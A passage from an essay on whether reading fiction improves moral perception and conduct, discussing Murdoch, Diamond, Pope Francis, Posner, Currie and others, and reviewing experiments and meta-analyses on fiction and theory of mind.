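Hampshire's side could say that M's change of mind means only that she would now give different answers if somebody asked her about D. Murdoch replies that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime and she had simply woken up one morning with kinder opinions. But M had to struggle against the temptation to enjoy her caricatures of D, and Murdoch thinks she deserves credit for resisting it. Murdoch claims only that M was doing something and that it was worth doing. She does not claim that M is an authority on her own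 mind, since people are often wrong about what they think and feel.

For anyone who shares Murdoch's approval of M, the example shows that moral effort can have value before it affects conduct. It is less clear that the effort could have value if it never affected conduct. M's new view would probably show eventually, perhaps in how she treated her grandchildren or her son's second wife, and an opponent could say that this is why we approve of her effort. Murdoch would not have minded this objection much. She calls overt actions "the indispensable pivot and spur of the inner scene" and denies that a pure heart matters more than what people do.

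The example does not settle whether M's second picture of D is truer than her first. Some people might say M deludes herself, Murdoch concedes, because a mother who could not bear to think her son unfortunate would change her mind in the same way. Murdoch stipulates that this M acts from justice or love. But D, as first described, was sometimes rude, and M's revised description has no kinder word for that. If M had looked justly, she might have found D youthful, spontaneous and rude. Murdoch wants attention to be both just and loving, and says that M sees D as she really is when she manages both, but here justice and love may lead to different views of D. Deresiewicz presumably paid closer attention to his rich friends too, but his opinion of them worsened, from charming to vain.

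M also does all this without reading a book. Murdoch connects literature to the example through M's vocabulary, because M progresses largely by replacing one set of words with another. People learn to use words like "vulgar" and "spontaneous" by talking about something they can all look at. An art critic can help a visitor who is looking at the same picture, and M could get help from someone who also knew D. Hardly anybody knows D, but thousands of readers know Miss Bates and can argue about whether she is a bore or a brave woman making the best of very little. Murdoch does not explicitly describe this use of novels, but she calls the study of literature the most fundamental part of culture because it is "an education in how to picture and understand human situations".

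### Mountains, and *King Lear*

Murdoch's account of how great art works starts from Kant's idea of the sublime. Kant thought that someone facing a mountain range or a starry sky feels distress because the imagination cannot take it all in, and elation because reason demands the whole regardless. He compared this feeling to respect for the moral law and thought it had nothing to do with art. Murdoch thinks he was nearly right but chose the wrong object, since nobody can ever take in another person completely. She says that art and morals have love in common, which she defines as the "extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real".

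Murdoch's example is *King Lear*. Readers have to give up their private fantasies and the conventional categories in which they place old men and ungrateful daughters. She says this is exhilarating, and also painful if they do it properly, which they hardly ever do. The play can have this effect because Shakespeare made the same effort when he wrote it. He attended to something particular that was not himself, and the play doesn't conform to readers' wishes. Cordelia dies, whereas in a daydream she would live. For about 150 years English theatres preferred Nahum Tate's version, in which she survives and marries Edgar.

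Murdoch ranks most novels below tragedy. In what she calls a "toy" history of literature, she says that nineteenth-century novelists gave in to convention, because they explained people by their place in society, and that modern novelists give in to neurosis. She exempts Tolstoy, and Pasternak in *Doctor Zhivago*, but puts George Eliot in the first group, which complicates Maitzen's defence of *Middlemarch*. Murdoch may have judged Eliot too quickly, since a page on which readers must feel for Casaubon while remembering his faults seems to do what she asks.

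She also calls the moral benefit of art "accidental". Art is not there to teach, and the love in it works at a deeper level than people's plans to improve themselves, so it is difficult to prescribe art for moral improvement. Someone who reads *King Lear* to become a better person is still thinking about himself.

### Why a lot of reading could do harm

Murdoch makes these claims only for good art, which she thinks is scarce. In a passage quoted by Brain Pickings (2019), she says that "perhaps most art" is self-consoling fantasy. The Marginalian (2018) quotes her remark that there is always more bad art around than good, and that more people like the bad. She allows that mediocre art can be informative, for instance about how other people live, in a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *What Iris Murdoch Said About The Role Of Artists In Fraught Times*. So a poor novel about coal miners may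 teach readers something about the work without helping them see the miners any better.

Reading a great deal could therefore make a person worse. Suppose that M, before she looks again, spends a winter reading novels in which scheming shopgirls marry gentle sons. She now has new words for what is wrong with D, and plots from which to predict what D will do next. Murdoch says that the mind readily puts its energy into "convincingly coherent but false pictures of the world", complete with a vocabulary, and she warns that a smart set of concepts can corrupt people very efficiently. If D does something generous, which might have changed an ignorant snob's mind, M can remember a novel in which the generosity was part of the scheme.

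Good books would not necessarily protect M either. Murdoch says that even great art cannot guarantee the quality of its consumer's consciousness. M could read *Emma*, a much better novel than the ones about shopgirls, and spend it identifying D with Mrs Elton, a vulgar and irritating bride. Novelists have the same trouble when they write. In an interview with The Spectator (1976), Murdoch said that, being an only child, she kept returning to relations between siblings, and that she felt "menaced by patterns of fantasy" that she was always trying to break.

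It may be that no evidence could count against this theory, because a defender can credit great art, properly experienced, whenever a reader improves, and otherwise say that the work was fantasy or the reader misread it. Murdoch partly answers this by holding that people recognise great works directly, before they have any theory of art. She begins her own theory from the judgment that Shakespeare is the greatest of all artists. A researcher could therefore fix the list of books in advance. It is harder to define "properly experienced", but Murdoch adds that even a shallow experience of something great can have an effect. This commits her to predicting that ordinary readers of great books should gain something on average.

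### Diamond on understanding without argument

Murdoch describes an obstacle that art helps to remove, while the American philosopher Cora Diamond is more interested in what readers can come to understand. Sabina Lovibond, a philosopher at Oxford, reports that Diamond sees Murdoch as an ally against the "departmental" view of morality, which treats moral thought as one branch of thought among others, with its own subject matter. If that view is wrong, a description of a kitchen or a child's walk to school can be moral thinking, even if it contains no moral words and recommends nothing.

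Diamond's essay "Anything but Argument?" responds to the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that Stephen Clark, who wrote about how people treat animals, had not given proper arguments. Diamond, a vegetarian herself, found many of the standard arguments about animals obtuse, and she denied that moral thought must take the form of argument. For example, a man who has always thought of pigs as future pork might read a story about a farmhand who has to load a pig she raised onto a lorry, and afterwards the phrase "livestock units" might sound wrong to him. The story would have changed his description of pigs without proving anything to him, and any argument about pigs has to start from some description of them.

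Nussbaum shares part of this view, and in 1983 she credited the point to Diamond. In the passage reproduced in The Floating Library's *Refusing to make any simplifying theoretical statements*, she suggests that a text could be moral philosophy by showing how complex and indeterminate life is. London Metropolitan University's *Martha Nussbaum's papers, 1972-1995* records that the *Journal of Philosophy* published her reading of the park-bench scene in *The Golden Bowl* and Diamond's reply in the same issue. Nussbaum uses James to give Aristotle's theory a fair hearing against its rivals, so the novel contributes to a debate whose terms philosophers already know. But Diamond thinks a novel may change what readers take the question to be, and may lead them to doubt that a theory could answer it.

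Murdoch would not have joined either of them in treating novels as philosophy. The New Republic's *Iris Murdoch* notes that she was the only eminent English-language novelist to publish serious moral philosophy, but Ekstrom Lindback (2023) shows that she insisted on a firm distinction between novels and philosophy. Most scholars who write about her have disputed that distinction.

An obvious difficulty for Diamond's position is that propaganda also changes people's minds without argument. A novel that leads readers to see a minority as vermin also gives them a new description, and they may feel that they now understand something. Diamond could reply that arguments also mislead people, and that readers have other ways to criticise a description. They can ask whether it is sentimental, what it leaves out, and whether it still seems right once they have met the people described. The last check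 is the most reliable, but it requires experience that the novel cannot provide.

### Pope Francis's advice to trainee priests

In *On the Role of Literature in Formation* (2024), a letter dated 17 July and published on 4 August, Pope Francis urges future priests to read novels and poems. According to Aleteia's *Unexpected request from Pope Francis* (2024), the letter is very personal in tone and lacks the teaching authority of an apostolic letter. In paragraph 7, Francis recalls teaching literature at a Jesuit school in Santa Fe when he was 28. His pupils had to study the medieval epic *El Cid* but wanted to read García Lorca, so he let them read *El Cid* at home and spent the lessons on the authors they liked.

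Like Murdoch, he hopes that reading will take people out of themselves. In paragraph 34 he borrows a phrase from C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary critic, to say that literature lets readers see "through the eyes of others". They develop an imaginative empathy, and he thinks there can be no compassion or mercy without it. *Literature in the human life* (2024), a commentary in L'Osservatore Romano, treats this concern with "sensibilities" as the letter's central theme.

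Francis also calls reading "a training in discernment" (paragraph 26). In his Jesuit tradition, discernment means learning to tell which inner promptings lead towards God and which lead away. The order's founder, Ignatius of Loyola, thought that a good spirit disturbs people who are going from bad to worse. Francis concludes that difficulty or tedium is not always a reason to put a book down (paragraph 28). A priest who cannot bear a certain character might ask himself why. Francis wants readers to examine themselves as they read, while Murdoch feared that anyone who looks inward will see only the self.

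Francis's other main image is digestion. In paragraph 33 he cites a medieval monk and a seventeenth-century Jesuit who compared contemplative reading to a cow chewing her cud. He says literature helps people digest and assimilate their lives. This is a more modest claim than the one he quotes from Proust in paragraph 18, that a novel can set off in an hour joys and misfortunes that would take years to know in life. Proust's novel supplies experience, whereas digestion requires experience the reader already has. Paragraph 36 is closer to the digestion image, since he says there that stories make readers more sensitive to others by awakening "faint echoes of our own inner experiences". If so, a story can awaken little in a reader who has lived very little.

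Murdoch would probably have objected to Francis's claim that people who weep for the characters in tragedies are essentially weeping for themselves (paragraph 7). He means this as praise, but she might have called it a fair description of reading as fantasy. He expects readers to find that their feelings are universal, while she expects them to keep discovering how different other people are. He also says little about books that make readers worse, and in paragraph 17 he writes of characters who "in the end overcome life's challenges", which doesn't describe Lear or Anna Karenina.

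Francis himself raises a serious objection in paragraph 37, where he quotes the poet Jean Cocteau telling the philosopher Jacques Maritain that only love and faith take people out of themselves and that literature cannot. Francis responds by asking whether anyone can get out of himself if other people's joys and sufferings do not burn in his heart. This suggests that literature can help prepare people to love, but it does not show that readers prepared in this way go on to love others.

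### Giving M a novel

The four accounts lead to different predictions about the same reader. Suppose D is alive and comes to lunch on Sundays, and M reads *Anna Karenina* over a winter.

If Nussbaum is right, reading novels should make M more observant about people generally. She might notice that D talks loudest when nervous, and she should notice similar things about a stranger on a train. On Murdoch's account, M should improve most where jealousy distorts her view, so she should become fairer to D even if she is no more observant about strangers. Researchers could test this by asking readers about someone they resent and someone they hardly know, then comparing their answers with those of people who know each person well and have no grudge. Empathy experiments that test readers on strangers' faces are relevant to Nussbaum's account but provide little evidence about Murdoch's. The two accounts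 also differ over a consoling novel full of accurate social detail, which could still make M more observant but, on Murdoch's view, should make her less fair to D.

Diamond's kind of change might not register on a questionnaire, because the researchers would have written the questions in their own terms. M might stop asking whether D is good enough for her son and start asking what D gave up to marry him. To detect this, researchers would have to collect M's descriptions of D in her own words, before and after, and give them to judges who did not know which came first. Even then, it would be easier for the judges to establish that M was asking a new question than that the new question was better.

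Francis's account predicts that how M reads will matter as much as what she reads. A slow reading, thought over for weeks, should do more than a quick one, and an older reader should gain more than a teenager, who has less experience to digest. Since he hopes for compassion, the evidence would also have to include what M does, such as whether she is slower to condemn D and whether she helps D when she is in trouble.

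All these tests require D to be alive, or at least people who knew her. In Murdoch's own version, D may be dead and M's manners were always perfect, so researchers would have little evidence beyond M's word that she had come to see D justly.

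## Why do critics doubt that reading makes people better?

No one has tested whether reading a novel would change M's opinion of D. Some critics think the experiment is unnecessary, because many people have read Tolstoy and Shakespeare carefully and do not seem to behave better than anyone else. Posner (1997), the judge to whom Nussbaum dedicated *Poetic Justice*, argues this at length in *Against Ethical Criticism*.

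Posner accepts that particular books have had moral and political effects. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* strengthened the movement against slavery, and many people credit Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* with bringing about federal regulation of food processing. But he denies that immersion in literature generally makes people better. He says someone could pick out a few books that do, but they would be a skewed sample.

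### Well-read people who behaved badly

Posner's main example is Germany, which people often described as the most cultured nation. Its culture did not protect it from the Kaiser or Hitler. Educated Germans served both regimes, many of them eagerly, and the novelist Thomas Mann spoke up for Imperial Germany during the First World War. Posner quotes the critic Geoffrey Hartman, who found "no hard evidence" that higher education or culture makes people more altruistic. In a note, Posner adds that there is no soft evidence either.

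Posner also points to literature professors, who spend their lives with the classics. He quotes the critic K. K. Ruthven's observation that they do not appear to lead better lives than other people, and are often virulent about one another's failings. Another of his examples is Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom he judges to be probably the best-read justice in the history of the US Supreme Court. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes upheld the compulsory sterilization of a young woman in a Virginia institution, writing that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Holmes read novels as well as Darwin, and Posner cites a letter that proves he had read Jane Austen.

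Some Germans loved Goethe and served Hitler, so culture does not guarantee decency. To show that culture makes no difference, Posner would have to compare Germans who read a great deal with those who did not. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because educated people held the posts in law, medicine and the universities that the Nazis most wanted to control, and had more to gain by cooperating. Some of the artists and thinkers he names, such as Wagner and Heidegger, are also weak evidence about novels.

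His remark about professors has a similar gap. If reading novels made one professor in twenty somewhat more patient with students, the profession would still have its usual feuds, and colleagues wouldn't notice the improvement. Still, Nussbaum recommends novels for educating judges and citizens, and an effect too small to notice would be disappointing for that purpose.

She could say that Holmes had read the wrong books, since Austen never asks readers to imagine being a poor young woman whom officials have labelled feeble-minded. This is a fair answer, but it makes the recommendation much harder to follow. A judge would have to know in advance which sorts of people he is likely to misjudge, and then find a suitable novel for each.

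### Great books with bad morals

Posner also points to the immoral content of great books. The *Iliad* contains rape, pillage, slavery and human sacrifice, and Homer apparently approved of them. The *Oresteia* is misogynistic, and there is anti-Semitism in Shakespeare and Dickens. Most readers accept obsolete ethics in an old book as calmly as they accept obsolete weapons. Posner explains this by comparing a book's moral content to a sculptor's clay, whose value as building material doesn't affect how good the statue is. He thinks that if great literature improved people by being great, Nussbaum could have used *Othello* to teach lawyers about race. Instead she chose Richard Wright's *Native Son*, a lesser work with more suitable politics.

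His test of whether someone really treats novels as a source of moral insight is whether they assign books with opposing views. Such a person would pair *Hard Times* with William Dean Howells's *The Rise of Silas Lapham*, whose hero is a businessman, and *Native Son* with *Prester John*, John Buchan's adventure story about a black uprising in South Africa. Nussbaum assigns only books that match her own views on social questions, so he thinks they illustrate her morality but did not shape it.

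Nussbaum wants readers to weigh novels against theories. In her view, somebody who has learned from Henry James to value fine perception should also read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who might lead them to doubt what they learned. This partly meets Posner's complaint, because Bentham challenges *Hard Times* more strongly than most novelists would. But readers would then depend on theory to catch the novelist's mistakes, and someone who had only the novels would have no such protection.

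### What Nussbaum and Booth concede

Nussbaum and Wayne Booth, the critic who compares books to friends, answered Posner in the journal *Philosophy and Literature* in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* describes the exchange. In "Exactly and Responsibly", Nussbaum again limits her claim to a few carefully chosen works, which she says can assist public deliberation by "cultivating and reinforcing valuable moral abilities". A person may fail to use an ability, so a well-read judge who behaves badly does not refute her.

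Posner's best argument is that "empathy is amoral", so understanding other people does not necessarily make a reader treat them better. He agrees that literature can help readers understand people they are unlikely to meet, and even that readers acquire experience vicariously. But a reader may also learn to see the world through the eyes of Macbeth or a torturer. Great demagogues understand people very well, and someone who studies the naive and generous characters in novels may get better at exploiting such people.

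Nussbaum accepts much of this. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) she writes that a torturer may be acutely aware of what his victim feels and enjoy it. Compassion also requires judging that the suffering is bad and that this person's good matters. In 2003 she added that neither ethical theory nor novels can do much for people who are "corrupt through and through", and that even people of basically good character make excuses for themselves when their own interests are at stake. So she concedes that reading is not sufficient for good conduct. She still claims that people who already care about others will treat them better if they see them accurately.

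Booth makes a stronger claim about conduct. In *The Company We Keep* (1988), as Posner quotes him, he says that anybody who has read many stories with intense engagement "knows" that they influence behaviour, and that the instruction in them "often works". "Often" allows for many failures, and the quotation marks around "knows" suggest that Booth saw he was appealing to readers' experience of themselves and had no proof. His book is also more concerned with what sort of company a novel offers during reading than with whether it will make the reader virtuous afterwards. By that standard, a narrator who treats everybody as an object is bad company, however the reader later behaves.

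That is a sensible way to criticize books. A critic can call Leni Riefenstahl's film *Triumph of the Will* immoral because it glorifies Hitler, without showing that it made any viewer worse. But this argument only defends judging art morally. It doesn't show that art improves anybody, and Posner's opponents have given up the claim that literature reliably improves conduct. Posner overstates his own case when he calls the effect of discussing moral dilemmas in novels "unproven and implausible". The effect was unproven in 1997, but his examples give little reason to think it implausible.

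### Are the lessons too obvious to be worth learning?

The American philosopher Jerome Stolnitz doubted that readers learn much from novels. In "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992), he asks what truth someone could learn from *Pride and Prejudice*. Because Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy never existed, it has to be a general truth. Without the names and the Hertfordshire setting, it is roughly that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which hardly anyone needs a novel to learn. Stolnitz adds that there is no method for confirming the truths people draw from art, as there is for claims in science and history.

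Great literature may contain less obvious lessons, but readers disagree about what they are. *King Lear* may seem to warn parents against putting themselves in their children's power, but Posner suggests that the opposite advice is better. Old people who keep control of their property attract con men, gold diggers and dishonest advisers, so they might do better to depend on their families and hope that there is no Goneril among them. He finds the lesson of *The Golden Bowl* just as uncertain. A reader can side with Maggie, or can side with the adulterers on the ground that Charlotte loses the Prince only because she is poor and Maggie is rich.

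The philosopher Noël Carroll replies that there is more than one kind of knowledge. Knowing that hypocrisy is harmful is knowledge of a proposition, and propositions drawn from novels do tend to be truisms. But people can also know how to do something or what something is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been told that the roads in Mumbai are overcrowded, but can still learn a good deal from a detailed description of incidents on them. Levine, discussing Carroll on his blog, applies this to moral perception. Aristotle tells people to be perceptive, while Henry James shows them what perceiving well is like and lets them practise it.

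A moral truth is often no use to someone who does not recognize when it applies, just as Aristotle's rule that light meats are healthy is no use to someone who cannot tell which meats are light. Emma Woodhouse would have agreed at any time that one should not humiliate a poor and harmless woman in company. On Box Hill she does it anyway because she is thinking about being witty. A novel that taught her the principle again would have been useless to her, but one that made her quicker to recognize a cruel joke, including her own, might have helped.

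So Stolnitz seems to be right about the truths but wrong to conclude that there is nothing else to learn. A skill is harder to check for than a proposition, though. Anyone can find out whether a reader has learned a proposition by asking her. If reading teaches a skill instead, a good essay about *Emma* is not evidence that she has learned it, and her own sense that she has become more perceptive is little better. Someone has to observe whether she notices more without being prompted.

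### Why trust a novelist about people?

Practice improves a skill only if the practice material is accurate. Some psychologists, including Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley, describe stories as simulations of the social world. Stories are supposed to make the rules of that world easier to grasp by simplifying it and letting readers take a character's point of view at a safe distance. Pilots train in simulators that engineers check against real aircraft. A trainee who spent a hundred hours in a simulator with the wrong aerodynamics would end up more confident than a beginner but worse at flying.

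The British philosopher Gregory Currie makes this argument in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He asks why anyone should take a novelist's account of how minds work as a guide to real ones. If a psychologist makes a claim about how jealous people behave, other psychologists may try to disprove it. Reviewers and readers mostly judge the same claim in a novel by whether it convinces them, which it may do because it is true or only because it agrees with what they already believe. The novelist also controls the outcome. If she thinks that cold men are warm underneath, she can make Mr Darcy turn out that way, and readers can come away with a false belief about real men.

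*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) reports that several experiments have shown that people easily pick up incorrect information from stories, even though they know that fiction writers do not stick to the truth. Wimmer and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the beliefs people get from fiction are more often right than wrong.

One answer is that readers can test a novel against their own lives. Deresiewicz, for example, could see whether his rich friends behaved like Austen's Crawfords. Such experience is a real check, but it works best on subjects that readers already know well, where they do not depend on the novel to inform them. Nussbaum especially wants novels for predicaments that readers have not faced, where they have little experience to check the novel against.

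Another answer is that a reader can practise noticing without accepting the author's view of psychology. To follow the scene on the bench in *The Golden Bowl*, she has to ask what Adam means by his joke, what he is sparing his daughter and how hard this is for him. Asking such questions is a good habit with any father, even if James was wrong about how fathers usually feel, so Currie's argument is weaker against this defence. But it still has some force, because in James a pause or a joke nearly always means something. A reader who expects the same at a family lunch may see hidden generosity or malice in a man who is only thinking about his food.

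### Tears for characters

Currie also suggests that feeling for characters might make readers less kind. People who have done something good sometimes feel entitled to behave less well afterwards, which psychologists call "moral licensing". Someone who gives to charity in the morning, for example, may feel less obliged to help a colleague in the afternoon. If empathy with characters has the same effect, a reader who has spent the evening feeling sorry for Little Dorrit may feel less obliged to help real people.

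This worry dates back to at least 1890, when William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman is freezing to death outside. He thought that people who repeatedly have fine feelings without acting on them get into the habit of not acting. As a remedy, he recommended always expressing an emotion felt at a concert in some active way afterwards, even if only by giving up one's seat in a horse-car.

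If habit is to blame, as James suggests, the damage should build up over years of reading and be worst in people who read most. Licensing, Currie's explanation, should instead be strongest just after a sad chapter and then fade. Either explanation could be true of some readers. But licensing depends on people giving themselves moral credit, and they may not give themselves much for crying over a book, since many feel slightly foolish about it. West's tears for a drowned boy in a novel did not seem to reduce her sympathy for real children. Currie claims only that licensing may happen in some circumstances, which is hard to dispute.

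### Stories that teach prejudice

Several experiments suggest that stories can reduce prejudice against Arab Muslims and other stigmatized groups. In "Learning Implicit Biases from Fiction" (2022), the philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend accept this but argue that if one story can weaken the association between a group and a bad trait, another can strengthen it. As Wimmer and colleagues put their point, the experiments provide evidence that fiction can reduce harmful biases but do not rule out that it also increases them. Goffin and Friend also argue that fiction is more likely to be a bad influence than a good one.

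The way stories are chosen gives the critics some support. A researcher who wants to reduce prejudice picks a story that seems likely to do it, while readers usually pick stories for entertainment. Popular fiction is full of stock characters, such as the sinister foreigner, because an author can introduce them in a line and get on with the plot. One sinister foreigner has little effect, but after forty of them a reader may feel slightly suspicious on hearing an accent, without having formed any belief about the people who have it. Murdoch similarly feared that bad art gives people false pictures, though she had in mind fantasies that readers enjoy, and a reader can form a bias without enjoying it.

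Wimmer and colleagues describe one way this might happen, suggested by a researcher named Best. People often remember a thing but forget where they learned it, so a reader may apply to real people an expectation that held only in an invented world.

Nussbaum does not contest the basic charge, and relies on ethical theory to correct what novels get wrong. This should work quite well on what readers can put into words, but seems less likely to work on associations they don't know they have.

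A story's moral defects might put readers off, which would give them some protection. Levine points out that nobody knows whether a racist novel creates racists or makes people angry about racism. Carroll thinks that a morally sensitive audience could not enter fully into a work that glorifies evil. But he admits that actual audiences may not be put off. His example is a wartime audience that already hates the enemy and so will not notice that a film about them is unjust. The people who most need the protection get the least of it, because they already share the story's prejudices.

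Dickens had one of the most powerful imaginations in English fiction, but he still needed someone who knew what prejudice against Jews was like to correct him about Fagin in *Oliver Twist*. In 1863 Eliza Davis, a Jewish woman who had met Dickens when her husband bought his house, wrote to him that Fagin had done her people a great wrong. Dickens defended himself at first, but he later put a kindly Jewish character, Riah, into *Our Mutual Friend* and removed many references to Fagin as simply "the Jew" from *Oliver Twist*.

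Goffin and Friend's argument is hard to reconcile with Posner's. Posner thinks readers who befriend wicked characters run only a small risk of going astray, and have an equally small chance of becoming better by befriending good ones. If fiction changes people so little, it cannot do them much harm either. A critic therefore has to choose between saying that novels have little effect and saying that they are dangerous. Goffin and Friend argue that they are dangerous, and so agree with Nussbaum that stories shape how readers see people.

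### Readers who already have the ability

The literary scholar Joshua Landy takes a position between Nussbaum and her critics. In *How to Do Things with Fictions* (2012), he argues that some works of fiction are best understood as a way for readers to exercise a mental capacity, rather than as a source of information or moral improvement. On his reading of Plato, for example, Socrates sometimes argues badly on purpose, so that alert readers can get better at reasoning by catching his mistakes. Readers who aren't alert, or who don't mind contradictions, don't benefit.

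Landy thinks the same holds for morals. In Chaucer's *Nun's Priest's Tale*, a cock dreams of a predator, his favourite hen tells him to ignore the dream, and a fox flatters him into shutting his eyes to crow, then carries him off. The cock escapes by persuading the fox to open its mouth to taunt the pursuers. Chaucer provides several morals: people should distrust flatterers, keep their eyes open, know when to be quiet or, as the narrator half seriously suggests, not take advice from women. Readers tend to choose the one they already believed. Landy thinks fiction can help people see their values more clearly but seldom gives them new ones.

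Posner similarly thinks that literature helps us, in Nietzsche's phrase, "to become what we are". Donne's love poems will not persuade someone who has never cared much about love that it is the most important thing in the world, but they may make a reader realize that he already thinks so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum replied to this passage, "That, of course, is what I have been saying all along." She uses "ethical" broadly, for anything that bears on how one should live, and in that sense Posner had given literature an ethical role. But he had also said that readers might discover unpleasant things about themselves, such as that they agree with Yeats's lines in praise of war.

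Carroll observes that novelists always leave things out, and that readers have to use their moral understanding to fill them in. Austen does not explain why Emma's joke about Miss Bates is cruel. A reader who did not already know that being called dull in public hurts would miss the point of the scene. So reading *Emma* exercises moral understanding, as Nussbaum says, but only because the reader already has some, as Landy says.

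Landy's view need not trouble a follower of Aristotle, who thought that lectures on ethics would benefit only students brought up in good habits. Similarly, people become stronger by exercising muscles they already have. But Landy's view does rule out the hope of using novels to improve people who lack the disposition. M had already decided to look at D again, so *Anna Karenina* might help her do it well. A mother-in-law satisfied with her low opinion of D could read the same novel and find her view of unsuitable marriages confirmed.

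### Perception or conduct?

Posner's cases of cultured Germans, quarrelsome professors and Justice Holmes are all about conduct. He grants that readers come to understand other people better, and denies only that this makes them more just. The moral licensing objection is also about conduct, since a reader has to feel something for the characters before she can think that she has felt enough. Both objections are compatible with novels training perception very well. For example, in one experiment listed on Currie's *Papers on learning from fiction*, people who had read a story about an animal's plight reported more concern for animals but were no more willing to donate.

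Currie's doubts about novelists' psychology and Goffin and Friend's argument about bias both concern perception. These critics accept that reading changes what people notice and expect, but question whether it makes their perceptions more accurate. If they are right, the link between perception and conduct makes the problem worse, because a reader who has learned to see a harmless stranger as threatening does more harm by acting on that perception than by doing nothing.

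Stolnitz's argument concerns only knowledge, not perception or conduct. Landy accepts that fiction trains people, but he limits who can benefit. A reader needs some skill to begin with if fiction is to improve her perception, and she must want to use that skill if it is to improve her conduct.

As long as Nussbaum claims only that certain novels make readers more perceptive, she therefore has to win the argument with Currie but not the one about Holmes. Anyone who claims that novels give people prudence has to win both, because prudence includes acting on what one has seen.

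## What do experiments on readers show?

Psychologists have tested whether fiction improves perception far more often than whether it improves conduct, largely because perception is easier to test. A researcher can give some people a story and others an essay, then give everyone the same quiz about what strangers are feeling. An experiment of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2013 and attracted much attention.

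### The eyes test

In *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*, David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013) reported five experiments in which they randomly assigned people to read a short piece of literary fiction or to join a comparison group. The comparison group read nonfiction in the first experiment. In the other four, its members read popular fiction or, in two of them, nothing. The second experiment had 114 participants and the fifth had 356, according to CultureCase (2014).

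The main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which uses 36 photographs of faces cropped to the area around the eyes. Each photograph comes with four words, such as "joking", "insisting", "amused" and "relaxed", and the participant picks the one that best fits the person's state of mind. People who had just read literary fiction did better than the comparison groups. Kidd and Castano claimed only that the reading "temporarily enhances" mentalizing, the ability to work out what others think and feel.

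This seemed to support Nussbaum, who values Henry James partly because his readers have to work out what the characters mean, but the test differs from what she had in mind. The photographs are already cropped to the eyes, and the researcher has already asked the question and supplied four possible answers. John, who sat in Blum's subway carriage without thinking about the tired woman, might get all 36 right. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition*, list other doubts about the test. Scores rise with verbal intelligence, and the test may measure how well people recognise emotions rather than understand minds.

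### Other laboratories try to repeat it

Maria Eugenia Panero and three independent research groups ran a larger version of the original experiment. They assigned 792 people to literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading, according to the abstract in LISNews' *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?* (2016). The team told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016) that fiction had not improved mentalizing under any circumstances in the half hour of testing. Samur and colleagues kept as close as they could to the original texts, procedure and online recruitment, and they also found no effect. In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) count both studies among several careful failures to replicate.

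In 2018 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They confirmed 13 but could not confirm the other eight, including Kidd and Castano's. In *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?* (2023), Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues split the eyes test into two equally difficult halves. 304 Japanese students took one half before and the other after they read a literary excerpt, read a nonfiction excerpt or did a set of calculations. The literary excerpt did not raise scores compared with the other two tasks.

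In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind*, Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues also concluded that Kidd and Castano's original findings had low evidential value. They used a p-curve analysis, which examines how far the p-values of a paper's significant results fall below the usual cut-off. A real effect tends to produce many p-values well below it, while luck or selective analysis tends to produce p-values that only just pass.

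Kidd and Castano objected that Panero's team had kept participants who had not read the texts or who had skipped a test of their reading habits, and that its random assignment had failed. Panero's team replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves…* that Kidd and Castano had not reproduced their original pattern even when they reanalysed the data in their preferred way.

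The objection that some participants don't read the text is serious for any online study. In an experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, 119 of 461 people got through their pages in less than two thirds of the time a very fast reader would need. Excluding such people left the groups somewhat less comparable than random assignment had made them, because the researchers removed 49 of the 159 people assigned a grief-counselling handbook but only 28 of the 150 assigned a novel. Those who stuck with the handbook may have been unusually patient.

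In 2019 Kidd and Castano published three preregistered replications of their own. Dodell-Feder and colleagues count these among the experiments in which fiction raised mentalizing scores. The replications also included a moral judgment task, which gave inconsistent results. According to Wimmer and colleagues, readers of literary fiction made moral judgments more often than the comparison group in the first experiment, there was no difference in the second, and they made them less often in the third.

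### Seventy experiments together

A single experiment's result can be due to chance, so it helps to combine many. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2017) combined 14 studies. A 2024 meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues combined 70 experiments, in which about 5,600 people read fiction and 5,500 did something else. The average difference between the groups was 0.14 standard deviations (g = 0.14), almost the same as in the earlier analysis.

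If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.14 means that the average fiction reader outscores about 56% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Among the young adults whom Dodell-Feder and colleagues tested, scores on the eyes test had a standard deviation of 3.7 photographs, so a g of 0.14 means judging about half a photograph more correctly out of 36.

The effect also depends on what the comparison group did. It was 0.23 when that group read nothing and only 0.10 when it read nonfiction, which means the average fiction reader outscored 54% of the nonfiction readers. So part of the benefit seems to come from reading anything at all. The effect was largest, 0.31, when the comparison group watched fiction on a screen, but only 14 of the 371 results came from such comparisons.

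The table gives the averages for each relevant kind of outcome, with brackets showing the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The right-hand column comes from a second meta-analysis in the same paper, on lifetime reading.

| Outcome | Assigned to read fiction (g) | Lifetime fiction reading (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | .11 (.08 to .15) |
| Mentalizing | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | .09 (.04 to .13) |
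| Judgments about outgroups | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | .10 (.05 to .15) |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | .08 (−.01 to .17) |
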